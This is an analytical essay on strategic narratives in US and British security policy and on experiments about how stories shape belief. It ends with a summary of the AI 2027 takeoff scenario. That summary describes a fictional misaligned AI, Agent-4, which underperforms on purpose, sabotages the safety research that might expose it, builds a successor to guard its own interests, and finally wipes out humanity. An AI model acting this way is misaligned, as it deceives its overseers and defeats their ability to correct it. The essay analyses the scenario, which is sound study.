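After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush had little trouble setting a priority because, according to Freedman, everybody could accept that there was a crisis. NATO's members invoked their promise of mutual defence for the first time, and within a month American forces were attacking al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan. The administration called the effort the Global War on Terror. In its story, terrorists driven by ideology had attacked America and its freedom without cause, forcing the country into war.

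Freedman then asked whether Bush had framed the priority in a way that led to a sensible strategy and that others could follow. A "war on terror" has no obvious end, because terrorism is a method and nobody can surrender on its behalf. The phrase could apply equally to al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Saddam Hussein, although the British inquiry into the Iraq War later found no evidence that Iraq had a part in the September 11 attacks.

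By the mid-2000s, the phrase "war on terror" was a liability even to the Bush administration, which had coined it. The Pentagon tried "Struggle against Violent Extremism" and then "the Long War", but neither caught on, and Bush himself kept using the original phrase. By then the government had put it on budgets and a service medal.

Krebs argues in *Narrative and the Making of US National Security* that the story also lasted because its critics accepted its premises. Democrats attacked the Iraq War as a distraction from the real war on terror, which supported the story Bush had used to justify the invasion. During the Korean War, Republican hawks had similarly strengthened the case for containment by blaming President Truman for containing communism too inconsistently.

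Krebs concludes that military failure tends to preserve a dominant narrative and that success makes change possible. A setback weakens the president and gives his opponents an opening, but attacking his competence is safer for them than questioning a story that most voters accept. A victory gives the leaders credited with it enough authority to tell a new story. The evidence comes from a few American wars and crises, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. But it fits the failure of SAVE better than the common view that a disaster discredits the ideas behind it.

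### Mr Y

In 2011 two serving officers, Navy captain Wayne Porter and Marine colonel Mark Mykleby, tried to write a successor to containment. Both had been strategic assistants to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They signed their fifteen-page paper "Mr Y", after Kennan's X. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars published it, though some sources credit the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Kennan had needed his pseudonym, but according to Pacific Standard's *Mr. Y*, this one was meant to help promote the paper, and nobody tried to hide the names behind it.

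New Security Beat reported that the columnist Thomas Friedman moderated the launch panel, which included Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to two Republican presidents, and Keith Ellison, a Democratic congressman. Porter called the paper a "non-partisan call for unity" in the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Alumnus Pens America's National Strategic Narrative*. In her preface, Slaughter asked for a story with a beginning, a middle and a "projected happy ending".

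Porter and Mykleby (2011) argued that containment had suited a closed world that Americans thought they could control. They wrote that in an open and unpredictable world, the United States should rely on influence, earned by prospering and by behaving as it told others to. Slaughter concluded that it should spend less on defence and more on prosperity. Porter and Mykleby wanted a National Prosperity and Security Act to do for the new century what the National Security Act of 1947 had done for the Cold War. Congress passed no such act, and "sustainment", their replacement for containment, did not enter common use.

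Kennan had described an opponent whose motives explained current events. Porter and Mykleby described trends, such as urbanisation, migration, pandemics and growing dependence on computer networks, and asked Americans to see them as opportunities. One passage does trace a chain of causes, in which illiteracy and high birth rates produce too many workers for the jobs available, failing farmland drives the young into badly governed cities, and criminals and extremists recruit them there. The passage is plausible, but it is hard to say who its hero is or what a voter should do about the problem. The paper's three investment priorities were young people's education and health, security, and natural resources, which are broad enough to include most of what a government does.

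Krebs thinks a narrative becomes dominant when the old story has lost its hold, the speaker has authority (in the United States this usually means the president), and the speaker tells a story and doesn't merely argue. Porter and Mykleby lacked the authority and told hardly any story, and it is debatable whether the old story had lost its hold by 2011. A single failure with so many possible causes can't show which of them mattered, but it does suggest that good intentions, famous panellists and a clever signature are not enough.

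### Luck, enemies and Bashar al-Assad

Porter and Mykleby wrote that containment had kept America prosperous and secure for forty years. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand that the United States would answer such an attack by bombing the site responsible. Kennedy decided to wait, and the next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw his missiles. If Kennedy had been less patient, containment might be remembered as the policy that led to a nuclear war, although Kennan's reasoning would have been the same. People who describe containment as a success rarely mention this luck.

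Kennan had at least begun with the other side's story, asking what Soviet leaders believed and why they needed an enemy. The Bush administration described an enemy who had attacked without cause, but Osama bin Laden's followers thought they had a cause. In their story, Western armies were occupying Muslim lands and believers had a duty to drive them out. An invasion of Iraq fitted this story so well that recruiters hardly needed to embellish it. Summarising the British inquiry's findings in *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, Chilcot (2016) said that Prime Minister Tony Blair had been warned that military action would increase the threat from al-Qaeda.

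Porter and Mykleby also argued that calling violent radicals "jihadis" accepts the radicals' claim to be fighting a religious struggle, when most Muslims might see them as traitors to the faith. They believed that such labels had alienated Muslims across the world, but gave no figures.

Another weakness of stories about individual leaders is that they blame one man's character for the faults of a political system. Freedman and Michaels's collection of essays on Western views of Middle Eastern leaders includes one by David Lesch on Syria. Bashar al-Assad succeeded his father as Syria's president in 2000. He had trained as an eye doctor in London, and Western officials took him for a technocrat who would modernise the country. After September 2001 he became an ally of convenience because Syria shared some of its intelligence on al-Qaeda. In 2005 a bomb killed Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister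 of Lebanon. Suspicion fell on Syria, and Washington withdrew its ambassador.

By 2009 American visitors were courting Assad again. In March 2011, as his forces shot at protesters, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said that members of Congress who had met him thought he was a reformer. In August President Obama called on him to step aside.

If Assad was a reformer, officials should be patient with him. If he was an ally, they should overlook some of what he did, and if he was a villain, they should isolate or remove him. In Rugh's summary, Lesch thinks these roles missed the main point, which is that Assad presided over a stagnant system that depended on repression, measured itself against Israel and saw foreign conspiracies everywhere. He was trapped in it, as his father had been, although his father had helped to build it. Someone who looked at the system in 2000 would have expected little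 reform, regardless of how the new president came across.

Not every contributor agrees that circumstances matter more than the person. The essays on Egypt's presidents Nasser and Sadat give more weight to personality, and Sadat's presidency supports this view. Western officials first saw him as a weak caretaker of Nasser's policies. He then expelled his Soviet advisers, flew to Jerusalem and made peace with Israel, which badly damaged his standing in the Arab world. Rugh adds that some analysts explained the surprise by pointing to "early signs" that they had missed. Such signs are easy to find once the outcome is known, so finding them later doesn't show that a better script was available at the time.

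### Iraq in 2003

At the Carnegie Council, an audience member suggested to Freedman that the Americans had invaded Iraq with no strategy for what came next. He replied that they had an "extraordinarily optimistic strategy". It assumed that Iraqis would be happy, a new administration would be in place, the Iraqi army would be more or less intact, and the Americans could leave quite soon. He said that nobody had asked how this could go wrong, and that the people who knew were ignored.

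Freedman was speaking of Washington, but the best evidence comes from London. Since he sat on the inquiry himself, its conclusions are not an independent check on his opinion, though the documents it quotes are. The executive summary of the Iraq Inquiry's report lists the assumptions on which British policy rested:

- The United States would lead the post-war effort effectively.
- The United Nations would authorise a short occupation and then take over the administration of Iraq.
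- Many other countries would help once the UN had given its authority.
- Rebuilding would take place in a secure environment.
- British forces could soon begin to leave.

Most of the later assumptions depended on the first two. If the Americans refused to give the UN much of a role, few other countries would send money or troops, the occupiers would have to do more with fewer people, security would get worse, and the British could not go home. Blair already knew that London and Washington disagreed about the UN, and that British officials thought the American body due to run Iraq was not up to the job.

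There were many warnings about what would follow an invasion of Iraq. Britain's ambassador in Washington wrote in September 2002 that Iraq would probably make pacifying Afghanistan look easy. Blair's chief of staff expected a wave of revenge killings. In January 2003 Blair told Bush that fighting among Iraqis was the biggest risk they faced.

In London, at least, people did ask what could go wrong. In March 2003 a Defence Ministry team, a senior general and the Treasury separately raised the need to plan for the worst case, but the inquiry found no evidence that anybody took responsibility for doing it. It also found that Blair never insisted on testing Britain's aims against anything but the best case.

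British troops entered Basra, Iraq's second city, on the night of 6 April 2003. They had no instructions on what to do if law and order broke down, and looting soon spread. The brigadier in command told the Chilcot inquiry he had decided the best way to stop it was to wait until there was nothing left to steal. By the end of April the defence secretary had announced that British forces would fall from about 46,000 to 30,000 or fewer by mid-May, as the optimistic story required. The inquiry estimated that at least 150,000 Iraqis had died by July 2009.

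Blair told the inquiry that nobody could have known these difficulties in advance, but Chilcot said that officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion.

The story about Iraq's weapons failed in another way, because almost no evidence could count against it. Chilcot described an ingrained belief in the British government that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological weapons and could hide them from inspectors. Officials judged the inspectors' reports against that belief, so finding a weapon would have confirmed the story, while finding an empty site could be explained as concealment. The remedy is to decide beforehand what would change one's mind, such as inspectors finding nothing at a certain number of sites that intelligence had identified as weapons stores.

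It is harder to say how much of the failure was due to the story itself. The inquiry mainly blamed poor organisation. No minister was in charge of post-war planning, departments kept useful papers to themselves, and Britain had little influence over American plans. A government with a gloomier story but the same organisation might not have done much better. But a government that expects to leave Iraq by the autumn has little reason to fix its organisation, so the optimistic story also helps explain the poor organisation.

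### Whether narratives cause policy

Many scholars of international relations would say that official narratives make little difference. Krebs gives three versions of their view. In the first, states have little choice in a dangerous world, and their stories only describe what they had to do anyway. In the second, the meaning of events is clear to everyone, and the narrative merely reflects it. In the third, a story dominates because it suits powerful people.

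Krebs replies that leaders have to justify large policies in public and cannot sustain one for long if they cannot justify it. He adds that the meaning of events is not self-evident, so politicians compete to define it. A dominant narrative limits what a serious politician can propose.

The timing of containment is awkward for Freedman. Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey in March 1947, and his secretary of state proposed the Marshall Plan for Europe in June, both before the X article appeared. NSC 68, which called for a large military build-up, reached Truman in April 1950. The containment story had been available for some time by then, but he hesitated over the cost. He approved it only after North Korea invaded the South in June, and defence spending then more than tripled within three years.

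Krebs has a good answer, though, because the invasion had more than one possible meaning. Korea had two governments, each claiming the whole country, so Americans could have seen the invasion as a civil war. Truman's administration saw it as Moscow testing the free world, and in 1951 it sent four more divisions to Europe. A Korean civil war would have given it no reason to reinforce Europe. The invasion explains why Truman acted in 1950, and the narrative helps explain why he also acted in Europe.

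A later dispute over the words "civil war" fits Krebs's theory less well. In 2007 Bush wanted to send more troops to Iraq, in what became known as the surge. His administration spoke of "sectarian strife", which outsiders might help to calm, while many Democrats spoke of a civil war, which Americans would want to leave alone. Krebs finds that Bush's wording never became the accepted one, but the troops went anyway. He can reply that both sides still shared the larger story of a war that terrorists had forced on America, and that his theory concerns that larger story. But a theory is hard to test if its defender can always attribute the effect to a different story.

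His evidence from editorials is also limited because it records only newspapers' opinions. Duck of Minerva's *Donald Trump and the Narrative of US National Security* (2017) doubts that the method would work now that the media are so fragmented. It argues that Trump exploited an old gap between elite and public beliefs, and that his campaign hardly affected the elite debate. If so, a narrative can dominate the editorial pages while many voters believe something else.

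Alister Miskimmon, Ben O'Loughlin and Laura Roselle, who study political communication, divide strategic narratives into three types. A system narrative describes how the world is organised, an identity narrative describes the character of one's own country, and an issue narrative describes a particular problem and what to do about it. They argue that support weakens when the three don't fit together.

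In 2003, Britain's system narrative was that the UN Security Council upholds international order, its identity narrative was that Britain is both a law-abiding country and America's closest ally, and its issue narrative was that Iraq must disarm. These had been consistent in November 2002, when the Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final chance, but by the following March most of its members would not support war. Blair's government said it was upholding the Council's authority, while Chilcot concluded that the government was undermining it. Even someone who believed the government's claims about Iraq's weapons now had a reason to oppose the invasion. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), Blair pointed to a coalition of more than forty nations, but it did not include France or Germany.

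Freedman objects to treating a narrative as a weapon with which a clever enough storyteller can control what an audience believes. He told the Carnegie audience that some writers seem to imagine a guided "intellectual bomb" that someone can plant in a Republican's mind to make him vote Democrat. He still takes stories seriously, and *Changing the Narrative* (Freedman and Williams, 2023) describes them as an arena in which states fight.

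American officials sometimes sounded as if they held that idea. In 2007 Robert Gates, then defense secretary, asked how one man in a cave had out-communicated the world's greatest communication society. Betz and Phillips (2017) answer in *Putting the Strategy Back Into Strategic Communications* that jihadist groups had a definite aim and matched their words to their deeds, while Western governments had no clear aim for their messages. They overstate the jihadists' success, since Islamic State was losing its territory as they wrote, but they are right that better wording would not have solved the problem. An Iraqi whose local ministry had been looted while foreign soldiers looked on already had a story about the occupation that broadcasts from Washington were unlikely to change.

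## What experiments show about stories and belief

Historical cases can't show whether a story changed anyone's mind, because the people who heard it were also living through the events it described. An experimenter can isolate the story's effect by giving it to one group but not another and asking both the same questions. Psychologists have studied how stories affect memory and judgement in the laboratory since the 1970s, and some researchers have recently run experiments on warnings about AI.

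### Remembering what the story left out

Schank and Abelson's idea of a script assumes that people in the same culture carry roughly the same sequence of events in their heads. Bower and colleagues tested this by asking 161 Stanford students to list about twenty things that people generally do in one of five situations, such as attending a lecture or visiting a doctor. The 33 students who described a restaurant meal listed 730 actions, of which only four were mentioned by just one student, and they largely agreed on the order.

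The researchers then tested whether readers confuse the script with the story they read. Eighteen students read 18 stories of about eight lines each. In one, John feels ill, checks in with the doctor's receptionist, looks through some medical magazines, undresses when the nurse asks him to, gets a prescription and goes home. The story leaves out the doctor's examination. Twenty minutes later the students wrote down each story as exactly as they could. When they had read only one story of a given type, 19% of the actions they wrote down were script steps that the story had left out. When they had also read a second story of the same type, such as Bill's trip to the dentist, the figure rose to 31%.

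In a similar experiment, 45 students rated how sure they were that they had read particular sentences, from 1 (sure they had not) to 7 (sure they had). Sentences they had read averaged about 5.5, and false sentences that did not fit the script averaged 1.7. Sentences describing steps that fit the script but were left out of the stories averaged 3.9, rising to 4.8 when the student had read three stories of the same type.

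When a text gave the steps of a routine in a scrambled order, readers tended to recall them in the usual order. But they remembered a departure from the routine that got in the way of the character's goal better than the usual steps.

The experiments used small groups of students reading about dentists and coffee, and the students still recalled two or three times as many stated actions as unstated ones. If the same thing happens with stories about AI, someone who has read several accounts of a technological race might misremember the latest one as including a theft by a rival country. Such a mistake about the text would not mean that the reader expects the theft to happen.

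### Why a longer story can seem likelier

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people's expectations follow the rule that adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. People who judge a combination more likely than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982 the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high guesses, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion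 and suspension together. The forecasters thus rated the whole story more than three times as likely as its ending. An invasion was easy to picture at the time, because the Polish government had imposed martial law seven months earlier.

Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. On average, they estimated its probability at 2.2%, and at 3.1% when the question specified that an earthquake in California would cause it.

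Tversky and Kahneman thought the added cause made the story seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a mild-mannered businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by probability. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it above his being a drug addict. That rose to 50% when the option added that he had done it to stop the employee talking to the police. Adding the motive can only lower the probability, because it excludes murders committed for other reasons, but it also makes the murder easier to understand. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge whether a cause would produce an effect than to judge how often both will occur. A forecaster may be sure that an invasion of Poland would wreck relations, and that confidence then raises his estimate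 of the chance that both will happen.

No forecaster saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The result shows only that at least one group's average was wrong, and it may have been the lower one. People who were asked only about a break in relations may not have thought of Poland at all, in which case the scenario supplied a possibility they had missed. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

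Other psychologists have argued that the result comes partly from the word "probable", which in ordinary English can also mean plausible or believable. Some readers might also take the shorter option to mean that the extra event did not happen, as if "they broke off relations" implied "without an invasion". *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay that applies the experiment to futurists' predictions, points out that this second reading can't explain the Istanbul result, because the forecasters who saw only the suspension saw no mention of an invasion.

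The fallacy also appeared in bets, where nobody had to interpret the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked 59 students which of two sequences of rolls they would rather bet on. One was red, green, red, red, red, and the other was the same sequence followed by a green. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does, yet 63% of the students chose it, apparently because it looked more like the rolls of a mostly green die.

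### The arithmetic of ten likely steps

A ten-step scenario, like a ten-step plan, can be much less likely than any of its steps. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is only about 35%. A reader who finds each step likely will probably think the whole story is likely too. AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of an AI takeoff, has far more than ten steps.

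The condition "once the earlier ones have happened" is essential. Suppose ten friends are travelling to a wedding, and each has a 90% chance of arriving on time. If they travel separately from ten different towns, the chance that all ten arrive on time is about 35%. If they are all on one train, it is 90%, because if one friend arrives on time, they all do. Multiplying the ten separate chances would wrongly give 35% for the train as well.

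Critics of AI scenarios can err in the opposite direction from enthusiasts, making a scenario seem less likely than it is by multiplying the chances of its steps as if they were independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will take over most programming by some date, and a 50% chance that it will greatly speed up AI research by then. Multiplying gives 30%. But the chance of faster research might be 80% if AI has taken over the programming and only 5% if it has not, which is consistent with 50% overall (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5). The chance of both is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%. Steps can also make each other less likely. Two runners may each have a 50% chance of winning a race, but the chance that both win it outright is zero.

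A second mistake is to conclude that the ending is unlikely because the exact path is. Of 100 possible futures in the ten-step example, 35 follow the story all the way and 65 leave it somewhere. Some of those 65 may still reach the same ending by another route, for instance because a different company makes the breakthrough or because it comes three years later. If 30 of them do, the ending has a 65% chance, though the story has only a 35% chance. If none do, both have a 35% chance. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't show how many of the other futures reach the same ending, so a critic who has done so still has to ask what those futures look like.

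Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make people overrate the chance of an outcome that depends on a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. For example, a nuclear power station might have a thousand possible causes of an accident, each too improbable to make a good story.

Counting cases seems to help people avoid rating a combination of conditions as more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because the first group includes the second. When the question described a survey of 100 men and asked how many belonged to each group, the error rate was 25%. It fell to 11% among students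 who had also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A prediction about the next decade gives people much less to count than these simple survey questions did.

### Imagining an event and hearing a story about it

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll published this experiment in 1978 with a second, in which imagining a good season for a university football team had a similar effect on expectations of its success.

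Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) found that people who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, thought the event more likely to happen to them. They then visited householders who would soon be able to subscribe to cable television. Some heard a description of its benefits, and others heard the same benefits while imagining themselves enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second. The effect was large, but cable television was cheap, pleasant and easy to picture, and few events in AI stories have any of these qualities.

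In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help people imagine unpleasant futures. Participants described their own circumstances, then spent about six minutes writing a story about themselves while the model suggested how each passage might continue. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and the story began with the participant learning that they would have to wait 14 months to see a specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, some participants read a story by an expert instead, and others used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

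Writing about oneself made the risk feel closer in both experiments, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's story. At that size, about 64% of the writers felt closer to the risk than the average reader did. The effect on policy support was less consistent. Compared with unrelated writing, support rose by 0.67 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.10 for science funding, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also changed their questions between the two experiments, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the topic. The effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the issue beforehand.

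The best-known summary of research on stories in general is a meta-analysis by Kurt Braddock and James Dillard (2016), which combined the results of many experiments. They measured the link between hearing a story and agreeing with it as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Studies | Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 |
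| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 |

A correlation of 0.17 is modest. If half the people in an experiment end up holding a belief, a correlation of that size means that roughly 58% of those who heard the story hold it, compared with 42% of those who did not. That difference could decide an election, though most people in both groups would have given the same answer whether or not they heard the story. The figure for behaviour looks the most impressive but rests on only five studies. The meta-analysis also compares hearing a story with not hearing it, so it can't show that stories persuade better than plain arguments or statistics.

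### Experiments on warnings about AI

Critics often say that warnings about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant saw either no headlines or five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

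The catastrophic headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but participants still thought present harms, such as bias and misinformation, more likely. The second experiment gave some support to the critics. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and well within chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few odd results are to be expected.

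This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make members of the public dismiss the problem of biased software. It is weaker evidence on whether talk of extinction diverts legislators' time and research budgets, which is the distraction that worries many critics. Survey respondents can rate every danger as serious, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose among them. The headlines were also very short, with little room for a plot.

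Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person, for example by referring to how a model thinks and makes decisions, affects people's opinions of it. They gave people in the United States seven or eight pages to read and compared their opinions before and after. Among the 718 people who read neutral articles, the human-like wording made little or no difference. Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Their opinions shifted substantially, and they began to use more human-like language about AI themselves. The content of the warnings therefore seems to have mattered more than the style, but the two sets of articles differed in almost everything, so the experiment can't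 show which part of the content was responsible.

A live audience moved in the same direction. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

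The median exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the middle person moved up by one range. The mean rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their estimates. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject shifted most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

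The survey had no comparison group, and people who attend a talk about a book with that title are unusual. Before the talk, their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, which did not assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Some attendees may have given higher answers to be polite. Soares had an obvious interest in the result, although the paper openly acknowledges most of these problems.

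### Lasting change, experts and action

Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all measured opinions shortly after people had read or heard the message. None of them measured opinions again a month later, when the effects could easily have faded because participants had met other stories and forgotten much of the message. The effects could also be larger outside the laboratory, where people may meet the same story repeatedly through friends, films and newspapers, as Hou and colleagues note when they discuss the effects of wording.

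Experts may respond differently from the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience of machine learning and gave each one of four short texts. One was an extract from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series about rapid progress towards superintelligence, and another was a news article about AI that did not discuss extinction. Concern about catastrophe rose slightly overall, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the dramatic scenario raised concern no more than the news article did. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

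Field thinks that experts hold settled views of AI, either as a controllable tool or as a potentially uncontrollable agent, and that a short text does not change them. He may be right, but only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. About 90% of the experts he emailed did not reply. Ministers and chief executives also have different reasons from machine-learning researchers to accept or reject a story about AI.

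There is least evidence on whether stories lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their measures, but their published analysis is mostly about what people thought. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilisation. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of connection to their own lives, and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. This fits the finding that people worry more about present harms, but the authors work for organisations that campaign or advise on such messages. Concern about jobs may also lead people to demand different laws than fear of extinction would.

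A story can also influence policy without mobilising the public. An essay that persuades a president's adviser, a company founder and a dozen wealthy donors may change what a government or a laboratory does, even if opinion polls stay the same. A survey of paid online participants would not detect this, so the evidence has to come from who read the story, what they said about it at the time, and what they did next.

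## AI 2027: a month-by-month story of takeoff

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to write out an AI takeoff as a story. It went online on 3 April 2025 with dated chapters, a panel of changing statistics beside the text, and two endings. In one, AI systems kill nearly everybody in 2030. Within seven weeks, Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it.

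The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialised in AI hardware; and Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger.

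### How the authors wrote it

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*. On its website, *AI 2027* credits him with foreseeing models that reason step by step in writing, American controls on the export of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. It also acknowledges that he got many things wrong. His record is some evidence of skill, but his scenario stands out partly because it turned out well, since people who wrote bad ones in 2021 didn't become well known for them.

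At OpenAI he also wrote detailed internal reports on how the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) might unfold. AGI is a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a newspaper column from the week of the launch, describes *AI 2027* as the result of this work after he teamed up with Lifland.

Lifland gave a fuller account of the writing in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined in the middle of that year, and Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in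 an imagined crisis, and took comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 also came with separate forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, the date when AI would automate coding, and the speed of the takeoff. The authors based parts of the story on some of these forecasts. Dean did much of the work on computing power early, and the authors copied his figures into the story. For AI goals, they listed several hypotheses and gave the AI in the story the one they thought most likely. But they finished the forecasts of dates and takeoff speed late, when moving the story to 2028 or making the takeoff half as fast would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Lifland said that these forecasts influenced the spacing of some events but mainly explained the reasoning behind a plot that already existed.

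Alexander then rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more engaging. According to the website, he wrote the fun parts and the others wrote the boring ones. Lifland thinks Alexander spent far less time on the project than the rest of the team but was probably a very large part of its success.

A month-by-month story like AI 2027 can be unlikely as a whole even if it picks the likeliest outcome for each month. Suppose that in any month there is a 3% chance of some wild event, such as an assassination or a financial crash. A writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome will never include one, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland said that the team tried to avoid this mistake, but that they probably should have included more wild events.

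### The plot

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. The story opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often make mistakes. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and by early 2026 a model named Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone.

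China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is falling behind. Its leader pools the country's AI research around DeepCent and orders his spies to go after OpenBrain's models. In February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. AI 2027 describes how the theft could work. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

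In March 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which can do any coding task better than the company's best engineer. It runs 200,000 copies, which "AI 2027" equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. But algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would with people alone, because the researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. By June algorithms improve ten times as fast. "AI 2027" estimates that about half of normal AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. Overall progress is therefore about 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1).

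Agent-4 arrives in September and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. AI 2027 attributes this to training that mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range, could not distinguish honest answers from ones that merely looked honest. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it treats the company's rules as an obstacle. It quietly sabotages the research that might expose it.

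OpenBrain's safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been underperforming on purpose and the noise interfered. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception at odd moments, though each clue could have an innocent explanation.

In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain. The safety researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

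The committee's decision leads to one of two endings. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 is far better than any human at office politics. China, frightened, offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the president refuses. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any real chance of controlling their future. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs persuade their governments to build weapons against each other, and factories run by AI are soon making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries make peace by agreeing to replace both AIs with a joint one, but the new AI is misaligned because both of the old ones were. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

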